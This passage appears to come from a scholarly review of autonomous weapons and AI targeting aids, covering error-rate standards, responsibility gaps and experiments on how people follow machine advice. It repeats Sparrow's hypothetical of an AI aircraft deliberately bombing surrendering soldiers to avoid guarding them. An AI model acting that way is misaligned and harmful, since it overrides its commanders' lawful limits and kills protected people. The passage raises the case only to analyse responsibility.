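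Simpson and Müller's r1 and r2 rightly measure the risk to a civilian. If a force attacks five times as often, its error rate per attack must fall to a fifth to keep civilians as safe as they were. This is a sound reason to set a lower limit on the error rate per attack. The same reason would apply to an army that hired five times as many analysts, but machines make such an increase in attacks cheap.

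A different worry is that every copy of a program shares the same faults. Suppose a hundred units each have a 1 percent chance of killing a family by mistake this month, so that one family dies on average. If the units rely on separate analysts who err independently, the chance that more than five families die is below one in a thousand. Now suppose all the units use the same program, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that makes every unit kill a family. The average is still one family, but there is a 1 percent chance that a hundred families die.

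A fault copied across weapons that run the same program is a strong reason to test the program before release, introduce it in a few units first, and be able to switch off every copy quickly. Simpson and Müller compare such weapons to medicines, which regulators license by type, so one approval covers every pill. The copied fault is not in itself a strong reason to require a lower average error rate, since the expected number of deaths is the same, unless one thinks that a hundred deaths at once are more than a hundred times as bad as one.

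A copied fault may also harm the same kind of person each time. Bo cites research on three facial recognition programs, all of which recognised men's faces more accurately than women's and were generally more accurate with lighter skin. A weapon could similarly be safe for most civilians but dangerous for farmers who carry long tools.

Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to explain why the average is then not enough. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, and 20 die. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and 11 die. The second policy causes fewer deaths, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the benefit of others, and many people think this is wrong. If they are right, a weapon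 has to make fewer errors than humans do among the farmers as well as in the population as a whole. This limit is stricter, and a maker can meet it only by measuring errors separately for each group.

Machines also fail in unfamiliar ways. An officer knows roughly how exhaustion affects a sentry, and villagers know to raise their hands at a checkpoint, but neither may know what a classifier will mistake for a weapon. A targeting system's reliability depends on where it is used, so a test result helps only if the test conditions resemble those of the war. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) gives the example of a rifle, which jams less often in a laboratory than in a temperate forest, and less often there than in a sandy desert.

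Uncertainty about a weapon's error rate calls for more evidence, not a lower permitted error rate. If a weapon makes no errors in 300 realistic trials, its makers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and new trials are needed when conditions change. A regulator may reasonably require a better test score from an unfamiliar machine than from a familiar one, but the extra margin is there to allow for uncertainty and should shrink as evidence accumulates.

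Much the same is true of errors that an opponent causes on purpose. Simpson and Müller expect enemy fighters to learn quickly which camouflage works against robots, and some of them to use civilians as shields. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool the others, and the enemy will choose the conditions in which the program does worst. The limit should therefore apply to the error rate measured while somebody is trying to raise it. Testers need to play the enemy before a weapon is released, and commanders need to be able to withdraw it if the enemy learns how to fool it.

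Finally, nobody can blame a machine. Accepting fewer errors from it, as some people propose, would not solve this problem. If it is wrong for someone to die without anyone being responsible, it is still wrong when it happens less often. The objection supports either banning such weapons or making people answer for what the machine does. Simpson and Müller suggest in a footnote that the law might do the latter by holding someone liable for every failure, even blameless ones, to give makers and users a reason to prevent them.

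The arguments so far support holding machines to a lower limit on error than people where machines make attacks more frequent, where fear no longer excuses mistakes, where a better design is available, or where the errors fall on one group. They do not support a stricter limit for machines simply because they are machines. Surveys and experiments address the separate question of how much error people in fact tolerate from machines.

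### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. The argument starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

Responsibility for a machine's errors is normally easy to assign. The manufacturer gives the operator control by explaining in the instructions what the machine will do. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns down the house during ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

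The next premise is that a learning machine does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and neither could the people in the building. A supervisor cannot always step in either, since some machines work too fast or have information the supervisor lacks. So nobody has enough control to be responsible. Matthias thinks that society cannot give up such machines and will therefore have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

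Matthias argues that knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform within 1 percent of their best would not settle who is responsible for an error, because such a figure does not guarantee that errors won't happen. Much of the later debate depends on whether this argument is right.

The argument also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because an armed force can stop a program from learning once it has passed its tests. Perhaps nobody can predict what the frozen program will do with a particular image, but its makers can measure how often it errs, and the program used in the field is the same version they tested.

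*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the problem to war. In its example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons for doing so, such as saving the cost of guarding prisoners, and has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for something else. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime.

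Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians. Sparrow argues that we owe this to our enemies as people, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

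The remaining premises deal with the candidates in turn:

- The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. And if the machine really makes its own choices, the programmers are like parents whose children have left home.
- The commander seems a better candidate, because we hold an officer responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But the point of an autonomous weapon is that it chooses its own targets. The more it does so, the less the commander's orders determine what happens, and the less fair it is to blame the commander.
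- The machine could be responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. If engineers ever built a machine whose suffering mattered as ours does, sending it to war would be no better than sending a person.

If no one can be responsible for what the weapon does, it is wrong to use it. Sparrow concedes that we could simply decide that the commander will answer for it, but thinks this would be unfair to the commander.

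The arguments against holding the programmer or the commander responsible depend on how far the machine acts for reasons of its own. Heller argues that autonomous weapons decide nothing, because they only carry out targeting rules people gave them. That seems correct for a system that compares sensor data with a list of target types. Such a system can kill surrendering soldiers because it fails to recognise a surrender, but not to avoid guarding them.

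Sparrow has another example that fits decision-support systems better. A fighter pilot sees icons on a screen that mark aircraft as friend or enemy. Software chooses the icons, and the pilot has no time to check them. The pilot makes the final decision, but Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the software is wrong. This question arises whenever a person must act on information that he or she cannot assess, even if the machine is not autonomous.

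### Responsibility for the failure rate

Simpson and Müller attack Sparrow's comparison between robots and child soldiers. Sparrow argued that both are independent enough to make it doubtful that their commanders are responsible, but not independent enough to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller reply that when the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducts children and makes them kill, no one doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is at least negligent, and so is giving one to an incompetent machine.

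Their own proposal comes from engineering. A bridge has to withstand specified loads, temperatures and earthquakes for a set number of years. Society could demand a stronger bridge, but at some point the money would do more good elsewhere. If a driver takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood that it was never meant to withstand, people may die without anyone being to blame.

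Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities must set and enforce a standard for autonomous weapons that includes how reliably they must spare civilians. Engineers must build to that standard, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions for which the authorities approved it. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone has done their part, nobody is to blame for the deaths that still occur. Simpson and Müller therefore accept a gap in blame but not in responsibility. People who sell a useful drug with known side effects, for example, are responsible for selling it and may owe compensation to those it harms, even if they were right to sell it.

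One might object that the bridge's users benefit from it, whereas foreign civilians get nothing from a weapon that protects the attacker's soldiers. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing such weapons to a dam. The dam may burst and drown villagers below it, but it still makes them safer if floods used to drown them more often than a collapse will. Civilians likewise gain from autonomous weapons if the alternative is a human army that would kill more of them. They don't gain if the alternative is no attack, and Simpson and Müller admit that such weapons might make wars more likely.

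### A death within the certified rate, and one outside it

A hypothetical drone patrols a half-empty stretch of front line and attacks anyone it classifies as a combatant. It recognises 90 percent of combatants and mistakes 0.9 percent of civilians for combatants. The area has equal numbers of each, and for every 1,000 combatants and 1,000 civilians the drone encounters, it kills 900 combatants and 9 civilians. A regulator has found that human units would have killed about 20 of the same 1,000 civilians and that no feasible design would kill fewer than 9. The regulator certifies the drone for this area at a rate of one civilian killed for every 100 combatants.

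One of the nine is a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe. The engineers built the drone to the standard, the regulator set the standard properly, and the commander used the drone where it was allowed. On Simpson and Müller's scheme nobody is to blame. The attack infringed the farmer's right not to be killed, but nobody violated that right, because it was permissible to deploy the drone. His family may still be owed an explanation and compensation. (Simpson and Müller describe such a death as "outside the tolerance level", which can mislead. They mean that it lies beyond what the standard requires the drone to avoid.)

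The farmer's death alone cannot show whether the drone has kept to its certified rate, just as one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether a malaria drug causes them too often. Investigators need a count from the whole fleet, and even that may be misleading if it is small. At the certified rate, the fleet kills an average of two civilians for every 200 combatants, but chance alone will produce five or more civilian deaths about one time in nineteen.

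Now the commander sends the same drones into a town where only one person in twenty is a combatant. If they examine 1,000 combatants, they also examine 19,000 civilians. They kill 900 combatants, as before, and 171 civilians, including a man carrying a pipe. That is 19 civilians killed for every 100 combatants, although the software is the same.

If drones exceed their certified error rate away from the front line, someone is to blame, unless there is a good excuse. If the certificate covered only the front line, the commander is to blame for using the drones elsewhere. If the regulator issued a certificate without saying where it applied, the regulator bears most of the blame. If the drones exceeded the rate at the front because the engineers skipped the tests on an update, the engineers are to blame, and probably the inspectors who let it through. If the enemy tampered with the sensors,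 the enemy bears at least part of the blame, though a force that knew of the weakness and ignored it bears some too.

The two men with pipes died from the same kind of error, but their cases differ in whether other people had met their obligations beforehand. This answers Matthias's remark about statistics. The people who deploy a drone cannot use its failure rate to predict whom it will kill by mistake, but they can use it to learn what risk they are imposing on others, and they can be responsible for that risk.

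Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that some deaths are nobody's fault. But they think the claim that nobody is to blame once everyone has met a reasonable standard comes close to begging the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set such a standard for artificial intelligence, as engineers do for bridges.

One objection is that real regulators, unlike the one in the drone example, don't know how many civilians human units would have killed. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because if nobody can say what a weapon's failure rate is or what rate would be fair, no one is entitled to certify it, and those who deploy it anyway are to blame for doing so.

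### What a commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts Matthias's premise that responsibility requires control and asks what a commander controls. Under Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gave a certain order, and would not occur without that order.

By this test, the commander who sends out the drones does not control the farmer's death, because the same order might have led to someone else's death or to none. But the commander does control whether there is any risk of such a death. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would call the killer innocent.

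A commander usually has better motives than that, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue in which the injured climber and one of the rescuers die. Whoever ordered the rescue has to answer for taking the risk, but is to blame only if the decision was reckless or negligent. Two commanders who take the same risk on the same evidence are then equally responsible for taking it, even if only one of them has a bad outcome.

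Matthias, however, held that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. If the manufacturer has told the commander that the drone errs one time in a thousand when it actually errs one time in ten, the commander controls the risk without knowing how large it is. Most of the blame then moves to the manufacturer and to anyone who should have checked the error rate.

With decision support, an officer who approves each strike passes Himmelreich's test for the particular death, since the officer's approval decides whether the bomb falls. Putting a human in charge of the last step restores formal control, but it may not give that person the knowledge that Sparrow's fighter pilot and the analyst with three minutes and no translator lack.

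Others would assign responsibility by rank. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This would give the farmer's family someone to turn to, and a general who expects to answer for every error has a reason to ask hard questions before deployment. But accepting responsibility in advance does not make the general guilty of something the engineers did. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, goes further, claiming that such weapons make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. That could be true if the machines keep full records and outsiders can read them.

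### Several gaps, and blame for the nearest person

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the debate goes wrong by treating responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four gaps, which can be applied to the officer who approved a strike on a family:

- A gap in culpability exists if nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A gap in moral accountability exists if the officer cannot explain the decision, because nobody can tell why the software rated the building as it did.
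- A gap in public accountability exists if citizens cannot get an explanation from the state, for instance because a private company keeps the program secret.
- A gap in active responsibility exists if the people who build or use the system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the training or motivation to fulfil it.

A general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does might satisfy the wish for someone to blame but leave the family with no explanation. Explainable software might help the officer but still leave the public uninformed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn, because many people each contribute a little to the result.

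Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Bo quotes Elish's finding that responsibility in some aviation cases "remained focused on the figure of the pilot" as automated systems took over more of the flying.

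A system can even make the operator's mistake almost certain. Bo uses the term "forced errors" for mistakes a person makes that earlier decisions elsewhere in the system had made inevitable. The analyst who accepts a bad translation with three minutes left has made an error of this kind. Disciplining the analyst would leave the next one with the same deadline and no translator.

Excusing everyone who relied on a machine would be just as wrong. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) writes that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Both dangers can occur in the same case, when a senior officer blames the software and an investigator blames the analyst. To avoid both, an investigator has to consider what each person, including senior officers, knew and was free to do. An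 analyst who could have asked for another hour and didn't bother deserves some blame, but more of the blame belongs to headquarters if it would have refused the request.

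## Experiments on people who receive machine advice about targets

Much of the research on how people handle machine advice in dangerous work goes back to a flight simulator experiment. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave pilots a simulated engine emergency. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 percent of these pilots followed the advice, while 25 percent of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

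Psychologists call this an error of commission: acting on a machine's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a pilot may let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the drift. In targeting, an analyst would make an error of commission by confirming the software's incorrect flag when the video contradicts it, and an error of omission by missing a clinic visible next to the aim point because the software had not marked it.

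The two main explanations for why people follow bad advice from machines are that thinking is tiring, so they use the machine's output as a substitute for looking, and that they believe the machine is better than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Linda Skitka and others that found some truth in both. When the contrary evidence was easy to see, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow bad advice. When the evidence took work to find, people's vigilance mattered more than their beliefs. Lectures on the limits of AI might therefore help an analyst who has all the evidence on one screen, but do less for one who has to request it from another office.

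Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term "automation bias" for people who follow wrong advice despite having access to contrary evidence. They call the bias weak if the person never consulted that evidence, and strong if the person knew of it and followed the machine anyway. Operators who had no reasonable chance to check, such as the analyst with three minutes and no translator, fall outside the definition, and the fault then lies in how the force uses the system.

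Five studies have looked at how people use machine advice in decisions about military targets. In one, people followed random advice most of the time, and in another, officer cadets seemed to ignore the machine.

### Advice that nobody could check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the greatest deference. In its first experiment, 135 students played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, and every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and each student said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then gave its opinion, and the student answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

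The robot agreed with half of the answers and disagreed with the other half, whether or not they were right. Students got 72.1 percent of their first answers right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. In a second experiment, with 423 American adults online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, and people reversed 67.3 percent of the answers that the robot disputed. That is almost exactly how often the invented reviewer followed the machine (two times in three).

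An accuracy of 41.3 percent is worse than tossing a coin. This can happen because people who are usually right lose more correct answers than they gain when they change their minds at random. Someone who starts with 65 right answers in 100 and reverses two-thirds of all their answers, right and wrong alike, ends up with about 45. The fall in accuracy applies only to answers the robot disputed. Participants nearly always kept the answers it agreed with, so the loss over the whole task was roughly half as large.

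Participants also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, after the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random and so gave no evidence that they were right. An officer who says the system's confirmation made the target certain may be reporting the same rise in confidence.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid had no more influence than its projection on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9 percent of the answers disputed by a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of those disputed by a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. People who considered the robot intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

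The participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The experimenters had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, deferring to it would often have been sensible. Their mistake was to credit the robot with an ability they had never seen it demonstrate, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

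The photograph held no clue to its missing symbol, so participants could check the robot's advice only against their memory. It is therefore doubtful whether this counts as automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. The study also had no human adviser, so it cannot show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague who guessed. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not try to model how armed forces identify targets. Their result applies best to an operator who receives a recommendation, cannot examine the basis for it, and never learns whether earlier recommendations were right.

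### Advice that people could check

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail, and they could often work out the answer. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

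In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as having undergone "extensive testing and training" and others as still undergoing both. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people at the bottom of their scale, which combines knowledge of AI with familiarity and experience, would change their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaks at 25 percent and falls to 16 percent at the top of the scale. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially overconfident. Their explanation is that people who know a little about AI are impressed by it but haven't learned to expect its mistakes.

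The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because the switching rate counts both changes that correct a mistake and changes that introduce one. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that experts reject more bad advice, or that they also reject more good advice. There were also very few people near the top of the scale, which went up to about 0.9. Three-quarters of the 9,000 participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

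Another result is more informative because it separates good changes from bad ones. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the changes made by people with little AI background were improvements about half the time, compared with nearly 70 percent of the time for those with the most background. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to take, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

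Most participants had good reason to be unsure. In the untimed practice rounds, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Following an adviser of unknown quality is hardly over-reliance when one's own answer is little better than a guess. Participants seem to have had some sense of how reliable their own answers were. After AI advice, those who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers, compared with 18 percent for those who had got all five right.

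Horowitz and Kahn found that describing the algorithm as well tested made little difference to people with little trust in AI, but made those with more trust clearly more willing to follow it.

### Cadets and civilians

Future officers did better on the same task. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) tested 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey of 2022 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52 percent.

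Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians, but the paper reports two sets of figures. In its summary tables, which cover all rounds with advice, civilians changed 23 percent of their answers and cadets 14 percent. In the text, the average rates for the experimental conditions are 11.6 percent for civilians and 6.5 percent for cadets, and the paper does not explain why these are only about half as high. Civilians switched about 1.6 times as often as cadets by the first measure and 1.8 times as often by the second. Neither measure shows which group judged better, because both count good and bad changes together.

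Cadets switched more often when they had read that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they had read that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made no significant difference to them (6.5 against 6.1 percent). The civilians did not respond to either factor.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as calibrated trust. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they had read, but chance decided which recommendations were correct, so the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets therefore based their trust on a description of the adviser and not on its real accuracy. Officers who rely on a manufacturer's account of its tests are in the same position, and their trust is justified only if that account is accurate.

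The most direct measure of automation bias comes from the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves. Civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 percent, but the totals include rounds where the advice was correct. For rounds where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that civilians followed it 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent, after adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex.

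Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that cadets were no less prone to it than civilians. Civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 percent of the easier rounds and cadets in 44.4 percent. Such aversion can kill people too, and they cite the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988.

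However, this count is hard to accept. About half of the advice was correct, so the figures would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds are about what we would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the totals include rounds in which the advice matched a correct first answer, then in many of the supposed rejections the participant had nothing to change. The figures for wrong advice are less affected, because only a change to the wrong answer counts as automation bias.

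Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why cadets followed bad advice less often. That is plausible, since cadets study decision-making and the use of AI, but students were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets attended an American academy and had chosen a military career, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. The statistical adjustment covers none of these differences. The result for cadets is also based on only 20 rounds in which they followed wrong advice. A stronger test would be to give AI training to a random half of a class and compare the two halves.

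Research in other professions gives some reason to doubt that experience is a safeguard. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. They also cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice made radiologists of every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

### Labels on a video

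Australian officer cadets appeared to ignore machine advice, whether it was right or wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 of them in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. Each clip showed a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadet could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but was supposed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

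Some clips had no labels. In others, boxes and labels marked objects the way real recognition software does. Neither accurate nor inaccurate labels made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. They probably did, but they often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the article's statistical model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates imply that in the clearer footage cadets made the correct decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera, so they shot most of the people with cameras. Accurate labels could have improved these decisions considerably, but they made no measurable difference.

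Accurate and inaccurate labels were equally common, so on average a cadet lost little by ignoring them. Ignoring them was therefore not necessarily a sign of algorithm aversion. The experiment shows that people can disregard machine advice that is of little use, but it doesn't show whether they would disregard good advice.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, which would matter a great deal in a war. In the clearer footage with the rifle and the camera, the estimated effect of accurate labels is zero, but the margin of error allows a change of about ten percentage points in either direction when a cadet is evenly torn between shooting and not shooting.

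### Soldiers who preferred human analysts

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Participants considered whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts. A key question for the project, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether decision-makers would defer more to the AI.

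Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and concludes that explanations reduced it.

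This study is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. The sample was large, the participants belonged to the armed forces, and the system closely resembled a real one. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars repeat the assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom untested. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

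A lower approval rate does not show that officers are judging better. Suppose that a list of 100 recommendations contains 70 valid targets and 30 mistakes. Officers approve 80 of them if they believe that human analysts drew up the list, and 60 if they believe that a machine did. If they are just more reluctant, and reject the same proportion of valid targets and mistakes, they approve 42 valid targets and 18 mistakes. If they instead examine the evidence more closely, they might approve 55 valid targets and 5 mistakes. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but only in the second have the officers become better at telling targets from civilians.

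Simple reluctance still protects some civilians. Officers who rejected 20 recommendations from the human list at random would approve 24 mistakes, 6 fewer than if they approved the whole list, but they would also reject 14 valid targets. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the approval rate does not measure.

Calling the reluctance "algorithm aversion" also assumes that the machine was at least as accurate as the analysts. If participants had reason to think it was less accurate, their preference for the analysts was sensible. The comparison does not rule out over-reliance either, because a soldier may trust a machine less than an analyst and still trust both too much.

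The effect of explanations is ambiguous for the same reason. If extra detail raises approval of the machine's recommendations from 60 to 80, the 20 additional strikes may be mostly valid or mostly mistaken. The abstract says explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but more thought does not always lead to fewer errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation that lists particular phone calls gives an officer something to check, while a fluent summary of why the score is high may only make the score more persuasive.

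The number of recommendations may matter more than how readily officers accept each one. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and a system that generates 50 a day. Officers who approved one in ten of the system's targets would still approve more than 1,800 strikes a year.

### Why the results differ

The Israeli result and that of Holbrook and colleagues can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people followed a worthless machine and had no human adviser for comparison. *Black Box Warfare* compared a machine with human analysts, and its reported results concern willingness to approve a strike. The same person could follow a bad machine most of the time and a bad analyst even more often. In both studies, people were more reluctant to rely on a machine when doing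 so might kill civilians.

The other studies had correct answers to score participants against. They differed in whether participants could check the advice, what warnings they were given, and how much time they had.

| Study | Could people check? | Warning | Time | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only against memory | The robot called itself fallible | Brief images, then no limit | People reversed 58 to 67 percent of disputed answers |
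| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | Yes, from the aircraft's features | Some advisers were still in testing | Seconds | Civilians followed about 18 percent of wrong AI advice, cadets about 8 percent |
| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, by watching the video | Labels might be wrong | Clips of about 20 seconds | No significant effect |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, but people deferred less when they could check. Similarly, within Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and could allow less time.

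Warnings that the machine can be wrong explain less of the difference in how much people deferred. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their cadets discounted the labels because the instructions had said that labels could be wrong. But participants in the robot experiments had also been told that their adviser was fallible, and they deferred the most. People cannot work out which recommendations are wrong just from knowing that a machine sometimes errs.

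Time pressure also cannot explain the whole pattern, since the people with the robot could take as long as they liked over each answer. None of these experiments changed the time limit while keeping everything else the same, so they provide little evidence of how much harm a short deadline does by itself.

The pilots in 1992 had contrary evidence in the cockpit, but three-quarters of those with the automated checklist still shut down the wrong engine. One possible reason is that they had to look for this evidence in an emergency, whereas the Australian cadets had it on the same screen. Another is that the checklist included instructions for what to do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias increases when a machine recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the analysis. "Strike this building" may therefore be a more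 dangerous output than "three trucks arrived here last night", even if both come from the same data.

The order of judgement and advice may also matter. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments answered before they heard the adviser's answer, so they had a judgement of their own to defend, whereas an analyst working through a list of flagged people sees the machine's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues recommend making people deliberate before they receive advice, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But their own participants had already committed to an answer and still deferred to the adviser, so this measure probably works better when people have evidence to deliberate about.

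### Habit and missing alerts

Each participant in the robot, aircraft and video experiments made only ten or twelve decisions, with advice that was wrong about half the time. An analyst may use a targeting system for months and find that it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which says that people made more automation errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People seem to stop checking when checking rarely turns up a mistake. Short experiments with poor advisers may therefore underestimate how often experienced users of a good system would miss its errors. But a good system would also make fewer errors, so the total number of wrong decisions could still fall.

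These experiments also provide little evidence about errors of omission. The robot always gave an opinion. In the aircraft experiments, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure omission errors because participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answer. The Australian cadets watched some clips without labels, but they saw so few clips that they hardly had time to start relying on the labels. An experiment on omission would have to let people work with a reliable system until they trusted it, and then show them a clinic that the system had failed to mark.

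## Surveys and experiments on tolerated error and blame

The people in those experiments decided whether to follow a particular piece of advice. Voters, politicians and senior officers have to decide whether a force should use a machine at all, given how often it errs, and whom to blame when it kills the wrong people. Researchers have studied both decisions, mostly by asking people about hypothetical strikes.

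### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past students had done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were usually their own but in one study someone else's. Before choosing, some saw how the model's forecasts compared with the right answers, some saw how the human's did, some saw both and some saw neither.

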